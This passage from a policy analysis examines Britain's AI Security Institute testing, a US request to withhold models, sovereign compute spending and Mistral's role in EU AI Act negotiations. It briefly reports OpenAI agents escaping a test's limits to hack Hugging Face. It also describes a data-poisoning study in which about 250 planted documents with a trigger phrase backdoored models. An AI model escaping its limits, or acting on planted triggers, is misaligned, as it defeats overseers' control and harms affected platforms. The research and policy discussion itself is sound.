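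Official claims are broader and harder to check. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the science ministry's annual report, write that AISI has identified "dozens of vulnerabilities" in pre-deployment tests. Narayan has said that the institute works with developers to find and fix vulnerabilities before wide use, Computer Weekly reported. Neither statement comes with a list of fixes. Secrecy is reasonable because a published jailbreak helps attackers, but it means outsiders cannot judge how serious the flaws were or whether the developer already knew about them.

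Early testing can also miss a problem. AISI was among the testers who attacked Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but researchers at Amazon found the technique that led to the June order. AISI may not have found it or, like Anthropic, may have thought it minor.

No developer in these cases postponed a release because of a British finding. The changes made the models harder to misuse, while the companies kept control over when to sell them and what to train next.

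Britain has also influenced developers through diplomacy. *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* records that, before the Bletchley summit, the government encouraged frontier developers to publish their safety policies. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and others did so. The White House had obtained similar safety promises from several of these companies that July, so the British request probably sped up publication more than it changed the companies' practices.

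### Open models and other countries' institutes

Testers can examine an open-weight model without the developer's permission, and a foreign government would find it hard to stop them. The AI Security Institute used tests of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, to estimate how far open models trail closed ones in cyber skills. Such tests give British officials a rough idea of how soon criminals will be able to download models with abilities that the best closed models already have.

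The tests give Britain much less influence over the developers, who cannot recall published weights whatever the testers find. A critical result might persuade a company to be more careful with its next model, but a Chinese developer has little reason to worry about the British government's disapproval.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri count bodies similar to AISI in ten other countries, including France and Japan, and write that Britain often helped to set them up. AISI has a partnership with Canada's institute and an agreement with Australia's. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments agreed to link their institutes in an international network. In their first joint exercise, members of the network tested Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta.

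Several national institutes use Inspect, which makes their results easier to compare. If institutes in five countries find the same weakness with the same method, a developer will have trouble dismissing it as one tester's mistake. The network could in theory also bargain for access on behalf of all its members, but there is no sign that it has. Each institute still sees only what developers choose to share.

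### The request to withhold models

In early September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and life sciences, to some American organisations. It was the first time the company had not submitted a new model to AISI before release. Anthropic said it was coordinating with the US government to give more partners access, both in the US and abroad. When asked about the omission, the Cabinet Office said AISI continued to work closely with Anthropic.

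An explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg the next day, according to Stan. Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, and Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the request covered these models too.

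Anthropic appears to have complied with the request. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to the company's model. OpenAI had let the institute test Astra at the beginning of the month but declined to comment on the request, and it is unclear whether the company withheld Sol and Luna. The request was not legally binding, but Anthropic had learned in June what could happen to a company that refused a request from the same government.

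A senior American official told Politico that the United States wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before sharing the models with partners. The official added that the developers were "American companies" and that the United States reviewed every new frontier model first. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) links the request to White House concern about the cyber risks of increasingly capable models.

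The security argument makes some sense, because a model that is good at finding flaws gives whoever holds it a head start. It suits Mythos 5.1, which only selected organisations could use, but is weaker for a model on general sale, which British testers could use like any other customer after the launch. They would have lost time to test it before release and any special access to its safeguards, while American systems gained very little protection.

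The claim that this was settled policy is also doubtful. Both governments had tested Fable before its launch in June, and AISI had tested Astra only weeks before Politico's story. American agencies may have finished their reviews first both times, but if they did not, the policy was newer than the official suggested.

### The October reversal

On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. American developers could again give Britain early access without getting into trouble with the White House, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times. Narayan confirmed the next day that AISI would keep testing models before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. It lasted longer for Anthropic, because the company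 had released Mythos 5.1 without British testing about three weeks before the first report.

Accounts of the cause differ. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that the *Telegraph* credited behind-the-scenes lobbying by Narayan. Narayan credited a summit that King Charles had recently hosted for ministers and technology executives. Reuters saw signs of a broader change in Trump's position, because his AI task force had said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents. These explanations are compatible, and the American agencies may also have finished the reviews they wanted. None of the accounts mentions a British concession, British computing or British models.

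Narayan told Bloomberg that he was "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest models. He was more careful about how long this would last, saying that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models in November, and it is unclear whether AISI tested them first. The evidence that access has resumed is therefore mainly statements by the British government.

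### Plans for legal powers

Labour had promised to end this dependence on goodwill. The campaign group ControlAI notes in a briefing that Peter Kyle, as technology secretary, said the party would make developers' voluntary commitments mandatory, and that the government later promised to give AISI a statutory basis. Neither promise has become law.

Pressure for a law grew after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. On 4 September, Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan to ask whether voluntary commitments were still enough (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Narayan (2026) told another committee's chair on 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". But at Labour's autumn conference he said he would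 not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, 2026).

Narayan argued that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities, because the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it and copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, thought the minister was "overstating the position". A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the copyright owners, which is different from a ban. Even a real ban on training in Britain would not affect a model trained in California. Nor would a private member's bill from the Labour MP Alex Sobel, which would prohibit the development of superintelligent AI in Britain.

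The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wanted laws aimed at the developers themselves. In October it questioned representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind on matters including their work with AISI (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). Its November report identified ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. The government has no statutory power to obtain a model and no power to restrict or halt its deployment. Developers do not have to produce evidence of safety before a release or report serious incidents afterwards. The committee also suggested a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm.

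Such powers would let Britain keep an unsafe model off its own market, but the committee acknowledged that most advanced models come from American and Chinese firms outside British jurisdiction. If British law required Anthropic to hand over a model before release and the White House told it not to, Anthropic would probably obey the White House and postpone its British launch. British customers would have to wait, and the testers would still not have seen the model. British law might have more effect on Google DeepMind in London, though its American owner could move sensitive work elsewhere.

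Some supporters of legislation want to keep AISI out of enforcement. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that becoming a regulator would threaten AISI's status as a trusted, independent technical body. Developers may well be more open with testers who cannot fine them. The September request weakens this argument, because AISI's lack of power did not protect its access. Parliament could give a separate regulator the power to demand models and let AISI test them, but developers would soon become more guarded if they saw that the regulator was getting the results.

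The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which ministers do plan to pass, deals mainly with the victims of attacks. It would tighten rules for health, energy and water services, extend them to data centres and require reports of serious attacks within 24 hours. Butcher reports that ministers also planned amendments on how companies running critical infrastructure should report AI-related breaches. These measures could help Britain withstand an attack carried out with a frontier model, but they would not give it a say in how the developer tests or releases that model.

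### The 2027 G20 presidency

Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in the summer of 2026, has focused on an international agreement. On 30 November he published a letter to him from AISI, which warned that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. AISI believed, though it was "highly uncertain", that AI's capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control it. It also found "significant limitations" in current safety methods, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

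Burnham offered four principles for an agreement: people should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and intervene; developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks; and AI should serve good purposes and stay out of the hands of bad actors. He told MPs that the experts might work inside the companies (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). That would go well beyond present practice, because experts inside a company could watch how it trains and uses a model long before it offers that model to anyone for testing.

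Before the Miami summit at which Britain takes over the G20 presidency from the United States, AISI is due to publish details of new international standards for discussion. Burnham then hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI in 2027, and he will host the leaders' summit in Manchester that November (Barker, 2026, *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*).

Both countries that host frontier developers are members of the G20, which gives it an advantage over British law. But the G20 works by consensus, and its declarations are not legally binding. Butcher notes that Trump has argued for letting American developers largely regulate themselves. An agreement that Trump would accept might therefore add little to what the companies have already promised the White House.

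The companies' position is uncertain. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, asked Burnham whether developers would accept the principles, given that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence on its use of AI for safety work. Burnham answered that some people in the industry had told him intervention was needed. A company can sincerely want common rules and still resist disclosing its secrets, so the test will be whether developers agree to specific inspections.

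Britain's G20 presidency comes with its membership and does not depend on AISI or a national model. AISI can help Britain use the presidency, because its staff can write a detailed proposal for testing and incident reporting, which other governments will find easier to discuss than a general appeal for safety.

### Earned influence or a favour

The timing suggests that Britain got its access through expertise. AISI was testing frontier models by 2024, before the government began its current spending on domestic models, so a national model cannot explain how the arrangement started. The only governments Anthropic listed as testers of Fable were those of Britain and the United States, even though France and Canada have national developers. AISI is also useful to companies because its staff find flaws at public expense and companies can reassure customers by pointing to government tests.

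But Anthropic's list also included private organisations, so a tester does not need government backing. Cavanaugh and Camilleri see growing competition for AISI from American non-profits and other public bodies. If a developer can get similar tests elsewhere, it loses little by refusing the British ones.

Personal connections are another possible explanation for the access. Lord Booth-Smith, Anthropic's head of policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, was Sunak's chief of staff when the institute opened. Anthropic has also given a global lobbying role to Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister. Onwurah saw a "clear conflict of interest" in Clifford's plan to remain chair of ARIA, a public research agency. There is no evidence that either appointment affected testing, and both came well after it began. But they show close ties between the company and the government,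 which make it harder to attribute the access to expertise alone.

The autumn of 2026 supports the view that AISI's access is a favour. When the White House objected, Anthropic withheld its model, and AISI could not compel it to share. A favour can still have lasting results, because when Anthropic stopped sharing new models, it did not have to undo the safeguards it had redesigned in 2025. A national model would probably not have protected Britain's access. The White House objected to a foreign government seeing American models before US agencies had reviewed them, and a British model would not have addressed that objection.

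Cavanaugh and Camilleri recommend that AISI put less weight on early access. AISI could help set requirements for British firms that check AI systems for customers, and research ways to verify what AI agents have done. Evaluators in the United States already use Inspect, and the White House cannot take Inspect away from Britain as it did early access. If British methods become standard, developers may adopt them because their customers and competitors expect it, but they could still refuse to let British testers use them on an unreleased model.

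## The United Kingdom: paying for domestic models and computing

AISI tests other countries' models, while a separate and much larger British programme pays for AI start-ups, chips and supercomputers at home. Ministers defend this spending mainly as a way to create jobs and to keep services running if a foreign supplier withdraws. Some officials also expect it to give Britain more international influence.

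### Start-ups and the Isambard-AI supercomputer

The Sovereign AI Unit, part of the science ministry, invests in British AI companies and gives them computing time. It launched on 16 April 2026, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government announces backing of British AI companies under new sovereign fund*. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), a progress update from January, had already given the unit up to £500 million. Rachel Reeves, then chancellor, announced in *Chancellor Rachel Reeves speech at the AI Adoption Summit* that the unit had made three equity investments and provided computing to six companies by June. The first investment went to Callosum, whose software lets AI programs run across different kinds of chip. The fund also offered grants of $1.3 million to $12 million for datasets and automated laboratories from its launch until 5 June, according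 to the International Trade Administration's *UK AI Sovereign Fund Grant* (2026).

The computing comes from Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has 5,400 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips. Each company in the fund's portfolio can get up to 1 million GPU hours, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. A GPU hour is one chip running for one hour, so the largest award equals using the whole machine for about eight days. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports more than 200 applications in three months, for a total of over 67 million GPU hours, which would occupy all of Isambard-AI for about 17 months. The government responded by doubling the computing available to companies in the fund.

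A million GPU hours is useful to a start-up but tiny for a frontier developer. OpenAI could supply that much in roughly 35 minutes with the capacity that Epoch AI estimates it had in December 2025.

### What the £1.1 billion hardware plan covers

On 8 June 2026, four days before the American order against Anthropic, ministers announced an AI Hardware Plan worth £1.1 billion. Computer Weekly's *Starmer announces sovereign compute strategy amid £1.1bn chip investment* (2026) presented the whole sum as money for the chip industry, while SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government's AI Sovereignty Plan* called the package an AI sovereignty plan. The UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) lists five main items totalling £1.118 billion.

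| Item | Amount | Is it new money? |
|---|---|---|
| AI supercomputer due in 2030, including £400m of chips | £750m | Described as new, but may overlap with an earlier promise |
| Developing and testing AI hardware | £120m | Yes |
| Training engineers and chip designers | £80m | £45m of it |
| Research on hardware security | £18m | Yes |
| British Business Bank stake in a private hardware fund | up to £150m | Yes, subject to final checks |

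Two-thirds of the money therefore pays for one supercomputer, which will serve researchers, start-ups and public services. It will join the AI Research Resource, the group of public machines that includes Isambard-AI. The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* of July 2025 had already promised over £1 billion to expand that group, and it is unclear whether the new supercomputer's £750 million comes out of that sum.

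A second £750 million pays for a supercomputer in Edinburgh that will model things like the climate and new materials. The roadmap had already announced this money, and the UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* describes it as additional to the hardware plan. RCR Wireless' *UK pumps money into sovereign AI* (2026) mistakenly attributed the £400 million of chips to the Edinburgh machine, but they are for the AI supercomputer.

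Ministers want British companies to supply some of those chips. They have promised to spend £150 million on new inference chips, which run finished models, if the chips meet an agreed specification. An earlier version of the promise was for £100 million. According to the plan, the most advanced chip factories are concentrated in a few countries and are hard for small firms to use, so a British-designed chip may still depend on a foreign manufacturer.

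None of the five items pays anyone to train a general-purpose model. The supercomputer could help with that, but only from 2030.

### The October Budget

The Budget of 28 October contained the next large package, worth more than £700 million for AI safety and British technology firms, according to Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026). HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) had set out the main items four days earlier. This time testing gained twice as much as investment in start-ups, with an additional £120 million for AISI and an additional £60 million for the Sovereign AI Fund. Another £130 million went to cyber defence, including a centre that will use AI to look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

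The largest item was £165 million for biosecurity, of which £100 million pays for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will give the laboratory up to £200 million in credits for their models. The same announcement promised to reduce Britain's dependence on other countries, yet the two American companies may contribute twice as much to the laboratory as the British government does. If the US government repeated its June order, the laboratory could not use its Anthropic credits on the models the order covered. Working with the developers might give British scientists an informal way to raise safety concerns, but relying on the companies' donations also gives the British government a reason to avoid quarrels with them.

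### Lumen Sovereign and smaller national models

The best-known British model project is Lumen Sovereign, from the start-up Cosine. *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model* (Constantin, 2026) lists backers including BT, HSBC, Lloyds, NatWest, BAE Systems and the London Stock Exchange Group. Each signed a memorandum of understanding to help shape the model. Such memoranda show interest but rarely oblige anyone to buy the product.

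Cosine calls Lumen, its coding model, Britain's first sovereign frontier model. *UK Sovereign AI* (Hazell, 2026) gives late 2026 as the target for delivery. Hazell works for the centre that runs Isambard-AI, where Cosine is training Lumen. The law firm DWF notes in *AI safety and sovereignty* that all of the training takes place in Britain. This matters to banks and defence companies, which may not want to send sensitive code abroad.

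A model that a young company trains on a share of Isambard-AI probably isn't a frontier model. Cosine could achieve more with its allowance by starting from another developer's open-weight model, as many small developers do, but it would then depend on that developer for the next version. But Lumen doesn't have to match Claude to be useful. BAE Systems may be unwilling to run a Chinese model, and during the June cut-off a reliable British one would have been a reasonable substitute for some of its work.

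George Williamson, who took over the Alan Turing Institute in 2026, has a similar aim. The institute is Britain's national centre for AI research, and the government is its main funder. *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off* (Stan, 2026) reports that Williamson wants Britain to have some AI it can use without anyone's permission. He accepts that the institute cannot match the big companies' budgets, and suggests that it build smaller, nationally owned models for start-ups. His argument is that defence, hospitals and infrastructure could lose a service they rely on.

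The Tony Blair Institute's *The UK Doesn’t Need Its Own ChatGPT* (2026) rejects a British equivalent of ChatGPT because of the scale and capital required. It proposes a national laboratory for open-source AI, which it says could influence AI development around the world. AISI's testing software, Inspect, gives this idea some support, since foreign institutes adopted it without pressure from Britain. But Inspect spread because testers needed it, so an open-source laboratory would gain safety influence in the same way only if it made safety tools that frontier developers wanted to use.

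### Continuity of service or influence over developers

The government has promised several kinds of influence. In its hardware plan, it seeks "strategic leverage" in the parts of the chip supply chain that matter most to Britain. Hazell reports that Narayan, the AI minister, defined sovereignty as enough leverage for the country to make its own choices. Oliver Ilott, a senior official at the science ministry, argued that investments like the hardware plan would earn Britain a place in global discussions. Ilott also wanted Britain to be the easiest country in which to deploy overseas models.

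The Council for Science and Technology, which advises the government, also defines AI sovereignty in terms of influence (EconoTimes, *Council for Science and Technology Urges UK AI Sovereignty Plan*, 2026). It warned that without urgent action Britain could become merely a "high-value AI customer" (Daws, *Council for Science and Technology urges UK AI sovereignty plan*, 2026). But the council also asked for trusted access to leading models, so it evidently expects Britain to keep needing foreign ones. In September, technology executives asked for £20 billion of investment in sovereign AI and warned that the country risked losing resilience and influence (Woollacott, *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI*, 2026).

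None of these statements identifies a test, safeguard or release decision that a foreign developer would change because Britain had its own models or computers. Ilott's claim about a seat comes closest to doing so, but Britain convened the Bletchley summit in 2023, before it had a Sovereign AI Unit or a hardware plan. Making foreign models easy to deploy is also hard to reconcile with threatening to refuse them.

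The case for continuity of service is stronger. Alwin Magimay of PA Consulting told SC Media UK that domestic hosting, open-weight models and the ability to switch suppliers give a business considerable control over its operations. If foreign companies still control the most capable models, he added, the business has "operational sovereignty, but not strategic sovereignty". Britain is paying for the operational kind, which could keep a bank's software running through another American order but would not give the British government more say over when the order ended.

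### Google DeepMind's position in London

Google DeepMind is the only frontier developer headquartered in Britain. If hosting a company gave a country safety influence, Britain should have more influence over DeepMind than over OpenAI or Anthropic.

British law applies to DeepMind's offices and staff as it does to any employer's, and data protection law limits what the company can do with British patients' records. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, ministers can also block the sale of an AI company or attach conditions to it on national security grounds. The Act came too late for Google's purchase of DeepMind in 2014 but would cover a future sale. However, ministers have no more power to see or delay DeepMind's models than those of any other developer.

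Parliament could create such duties, and they would be easier to enforce against managers in London than in San Francisco. An export control on models would be less effective, because a British licence requirement cannot stop the export of a model that was never in Britain. Narayan himself says Britain lacks the data centres to train the most advanced AI, so researchers in London may well be working on a model that sits on servers abroad.

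Ministers present DeepMind as a selling point for Britain. In *Liz Kendall's speech at Bloomberg*, the then technology secretary listed its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, among Britain's strengths and praised the country's light regulation and AISI's expertise. Ministers would find it hard to make that pitch while threatening to make life difficult for the company. Google could move some of the work abroad, and researchers who refused to go might join a competitor. It is unclear whether British officials have ever privately used the presence of DeepMind's staff as leverage.

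Safeguard changes provide some evidence that a developer's location matters little. The most detailed accounts of British testers changing a developer's safeguards come from Anthropic and OpenAI, both based in San Francisco. DeepMind may have made similar changes without publishing them, but the other two companies show that a developer doesn't need a British headquarters to give British testers access.

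### Spending on models or on testing

AISI's predecessor started with £100 million, less than a seventh of the price of the new AI supercomputer, though the institute's current budget is unclear. Its testers led two frontier developers to change their safeguards, while Britain's support for domestic models has produced no comparable result. This suggests that a government seeking safety influence should pay for testers first.

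Moving the whole £750 million to AISI would not necessarily multiply its influence. In September 2026 the institute had the staff to test Anthropic's new model but not the company's permission, and a larger budget would not have changed the White House's position. More money could pay for longer attempts to break safeguards, better ways of detecting models that hide their abilities, and more tests of open-weight models, which AISI can run without permission. Beyond some point, though, AISI is limited more by what developers are willing to share than by its budget. The supercomputer also has other purposes, such as medical research, so it would be unfair to judge it only by its effect on Anthropic.

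Supporters of domestic spending can reply that good testing itself depends on domestic computers and skilled people. Hazell reports that AISI used Isambard-AI to study data poisoning with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. In data poisoning, an attacker plants text in a model's training data so that the model misbehaves when a prompt contains a trigger phrase. The researchers trained models of several sizes and found that about 250 planted documents were enough to create this hidden flaw, even in a model with 13 billion parameters. They needed to control the training, so they could not have run the experiment on a finished commercial product.

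The Bennett School (2025), a public policy school at Cambridge, makes a broader version of the argument. It observes that AISI evaluates frontier models, while hundreds of AI systems already used in hospitals, councils and welfare offices can be inspected only if the vendor agrees. It argues that a state controlling the data and infrastructure can insist on an audit. That power would help a hospital check whether its software treats patients fairly, but it would not give AISI access to an unreleased model in California. On military AI, the trade body techUK argues in *The UK's defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance* that a buyer who cannot identify a system's failures has to rely on the vendor. It recommends rigorous testing, which a buyer can do on a foreign model as well as a British one.

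The need for talent is harder to assess. Start-ups such as Cosine train engineers who might later work for AISI, but until then they compete with it for the same people and can offer them shares. Public computing helps more directly, because a tester can use Isambard-AI while remaining a civil servant. The models in the poisoning study were experiments that nobody needed to sell or update, so testers' needs justify spending on computers and staff much more than on a commercial model like Lumen.

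## France: a national developer and its effect on safety policy

Britain hopes that start-ups like Cosine will give it a domestic model, but France already has a company, Mistral AI, that trains large general-purpose models from scratch. Arthur Mensch, formerly of Google DeepMind, founded it in Paris in April 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, both formerly of Meta. If a national developer brings safety influence, France should have some. But France may also show a drawback, because a government with a developer to protect may want weaker safety rules for everyone.

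### Mistral's distance from the frontier

Mistral released a public preview of Large 4, its most capable model, on 6 October 2026 and published the weights on 29 October. Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, reports that Large 4 scored 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of AI agents that write and run code. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had the same score, while Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. In blind comparisons that Mistral published, graders preferred Claude Opus 5.5's code to Large 4's in 78% of cases. The preview cost more than four times as much per task as open models of similar ability.

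Mistral makes its boldest claims about cybersecurity. Pierre Stock, its vice-president of science, called Large 4 the best open-weight model for cyber work. But Mistral's own chart of results from one independent cyber index shows Large 4 at 51%, behind two Chinese open-weight models at 56% and 57%. LeMagIT's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Mistral Large 4* (2026) nevertheless concludes that outside tests support the company's cyber claims, though they also show weaknesses in programming.

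Mistral compared Large 4 with Kimi K3. Days later Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which led the open-weight models in December. So in a dispute with an American developer, France's alternative is barely better than that of any country that can download Kimi. Stock responds that Chinese models may fall under export controls or contain hidden changes that leak a company's secrets. Those are good reasons for a ministry that shares his concerns to choose Mistral, but that choice poses no threat to OpenAI.

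### Shareholders, chips and customers

In September 2026 Mistral raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, according to its *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. Samsung led the round, and the Scaleup Europe Fund was one of the co-leads. The European Commission set up that fund so that large technology companies would not have to raise money abroad, according to *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026). Other investors included Luxembourg, the French public investment bank Bpifrance, and several American investors, among them Nvidia. A year earlier ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, had announced a €1.3 billion investment (ASML, 2025), which gave it 11% of Mistral and a seat on its strategic committee, according to École polytechnique. Public money therefore supports Mistral, but industrial companies led its last two rounds.

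The whole €3 billion is less than a tenth of what OpenAI committed to computing for 2026. Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips in its own data centres. Each chip has roughly the computing power of two and a half H100s, so the cluster has well under 1% of the capacity that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The cluster is also less than twice as powerful as Isambard-AI in Bristol. So Britain already owns a machine that could train a model like Large 4, given several months' exclusive use, but it has no team like Mistral's to do it.

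Mistral has reduced its dependence on American cloud companies more than its dependence on American chips. In February 2024 it agreed to distribute models through Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft invested €15 million. It now offers Large 4 on a European service that it runs without other digital providers. But Nvidia still supplies the chips. If the United States refused export licences, Mistral could keep its present cluster running but would struggle to train a much larger model. According to Le Recul's *Mistral héberge désormais un modèle chinois*, the company also hosts GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. The United States has blacklisted Z.ai since January 2025.

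The French state is trying to buy its AI from French developers. Four days after the June order against Anthropic, David Amiel, the minister for public accounts, presented a plan to equip all state officials with sovereign AI tools. The state now forbids officials to use services like ChatGPT and requires them to use a French model instead (Imperatrice 2026, *ChatGPT interdit aux fonctionnaires*). This protects sensitive data and keeps offices running if American services are cut off. But it gives France little leverage, because a government that has already stopped using ChatGPT cannot threaten to take its business away from OpenAI.

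### Mistral's own safety practice

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Mistral and 15 other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework before the Paris summit in February 2025, describing which risks it would consider intolerable and what it would do if a model came close to them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind met the deadline, but Mistral missed it. SaferAI, a French non-profit that grades developers' risk management, had placed Mistral near the bottom of its ratings in October 2024.

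Mistral received another poor assessment in May 2025 from Enkrypt AI, an American company that sells AI security tools. Enkrypt found that two of Mistral's Pixtral models were 18 to 40 times as likely as leading closed models to give dangerous information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Enkrypt has a commercial interest in such findings, but the gap is too large for that alone to explain.

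In July 2025 Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, signed an open letter from European companies asking the EU to pause its AI Act for two years. Within days Mistral became one of the first developers to sign the voluntary code that helps companies comply with the Act. The code's safety chapter requires developers to write a risk framework and send it to EU officials, but they don't have to publish it in full.

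Mistral tested Large 4 more openly. For the three weeks before releasing the weights, it gave cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and unnamed "state authorities" a version with less moderation and stronger cyber abilities. Officials could therefore examine the model while Mistral could still withhold its weights, though anyone could already use the preview. The company has not described any changes the authorities requested.

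Mistral reports that the finished Large 4 model refused 96.6% of malicious cyber requests in three public test sets, compared with 94% for Kimi K3 and 51% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Users can train these refusals away, so the figure is a better guide to careless misuse than to determined misuse. Mistral also advertises that the model rarely refuses legitimate work. On a test in which models must reproduce a real software flaw and then patch it, Large 4 scored 82%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused.

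Fewer refusals can help defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the defenders first tried Anthropic's models, which declined much of the work, then switched to an open model from Z.ai. But attackers also need to reproduce flaws, so a more permissive model can help them too. A national developer was supposed to set an example of stricter practice for American companies to copy, but in cybersecurity Mistral is competing with them by being more permissive.

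### The 2023 fight over foundation models

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 as a product-safety law, with stricter rules for riskier uses. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament also wanted to impose duties on developers of general-purpose models, then called "foundation models". By the autumn of 2023 negotiators were discussing two tiers, with heavier duties for developers of the most capable models. On 10 November Parliament's representatives walked out of a meeting because France, Germany and Italy would not accept binding duties on model developers.

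A few days later, Mensch used X to set out Mistral's position. He supported hard law on the safety of products such as medical assistants, and thought voluntary commitments were worth little. But he opposed regulating the model underneath a product, which he compared to regulating a programming language because criminals can write malware in it. He argued that developers would make safer models anyway because companies selling regulated products would demand them. If lawmakers insisted on singling out some models, he wanted them to use tests of the finished model or, as second best, a training compute threshold.

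The three governments circulated a joint paper that month. They argued that the risks came from how people applied AI, and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish model cards, short documents on what a model can do and where it fails. They would face no sanctions at first, though governments could add them if companies broke the code.

| Issue | Mistral | France, Germany and Italy | Final Act |
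|---|---|---|---|
| Duties on the model itself | None; regulate products | Codes of conduct and model cards | Binding duties, with a code as one way to comply |
| Stricter tier | Opposed; if unavoidable, based on tests or compute | Same code for all developers | Yes, presumed above 10²⁵ operations of training compute |
| Open models | Wanted freedom to publish them | Wanted to protect European innovation | Exempt from some duties unless they pose systemic risk |
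| Penalties | For unsafe products | None at first | Fines |

In the deal negotiators reached in December 2023, France gained a role for codes, relief for open models and a threshold that spared most small developers. It lost on the main point, because the law applies to the models themselves and requires testing and incident reporting for the most capable ones. Days after the deal, President Emmanuel Macron complained that Europe risked regulating things it would no longer produce. France resisted the text until shortly before the member states' ambassadors endorsed it unanimously on 2 February 2024.

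### Mistral's part in the French position

Mistral had access to the government. Cédric O, the minister for digital affairs until May 2022, became a Mistral adviser and shareholder. In September 2023 the prime minister appointed O and Mensch to a committee advising on generative AI.

The timing also suggests that Mistral influenced France's position. In the first half of 2022, before Mistral existed, France chaired the Council, the body in which member states negotiate EU laws, and circulated a draft that would have placed some duties on general-purpose AI. Eighteen months later, France was leading the resistance to such duties. But the 2022 draft may have reflected what France thought other member states would accept rather than what it wanted, and ChatGPT had since raised the economic stakes for every government.

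The evidence from the other two governments is mixed. Germany, which had its own developer, Aleph Alpha, sided with France. Italy did too, although it had no developer of similar prominence, so a government can evidently oppose such duties without a national champion. France also did not simply repeat Mistral's position. Mensch disparaged voluntary promises, but the three governments proposed a system that would at first have depended on something close to such promises.

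Mistral probably made France's resistance stronger and more persistent without being its only cause. A minister arguing for lighter rules could point to a promising French company, which persuades colleagues better than an abstract appeal to innovation. This is awkward for the claim that a national developer brings safety influence, because the best-documented effect of having one on French policy is that the government tried to weaken a law that would also bind American developers.

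Defenders of the French position reply that strict rules written without European developers would entrench American developers. A company of a few dozen people cannot spread the cost of lawyers and testers over a vast business as Google can. Mensch warned that a two-tier law would divide the industry into incumbents who could afford to scale up and newcomers who could not. Lawmakers with no developer at home would also have to learn from American companies which safeguards are practical, and those companies would be unlikely to recommend safeguards that suit their rivals.

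The argument about costs is sound, but it is a better argument for helping small developers or setting a high threshold than for a law without duties on models. The three governments rejected an exemption for small developers because they feared customers would trust European models less. Weaker rules would also have helped American companies, and OpenAI had separately lobbied Brussels for weaker rules. When Mistral announced its deal with Microsoft on 26 February 2024, weeks after the ambassadors had endorsed the text, several members of the European Parliament felt they had been misled about whose independence was at stake.

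Mistral may no longer be below the threshold of 10²⁵ operations that triggers the heavier duties. At ordinary efficiency, 3,800 Grace Blackwell chips perform that many operations in one to two months, so Large 4 has probably crossed the threshold. The company has had time to grow large enough to meet those duties, and investors have just put €3 billion into it, which suggests that the law did not keep newcomers out of the market.

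### The Paris summit and INESIA

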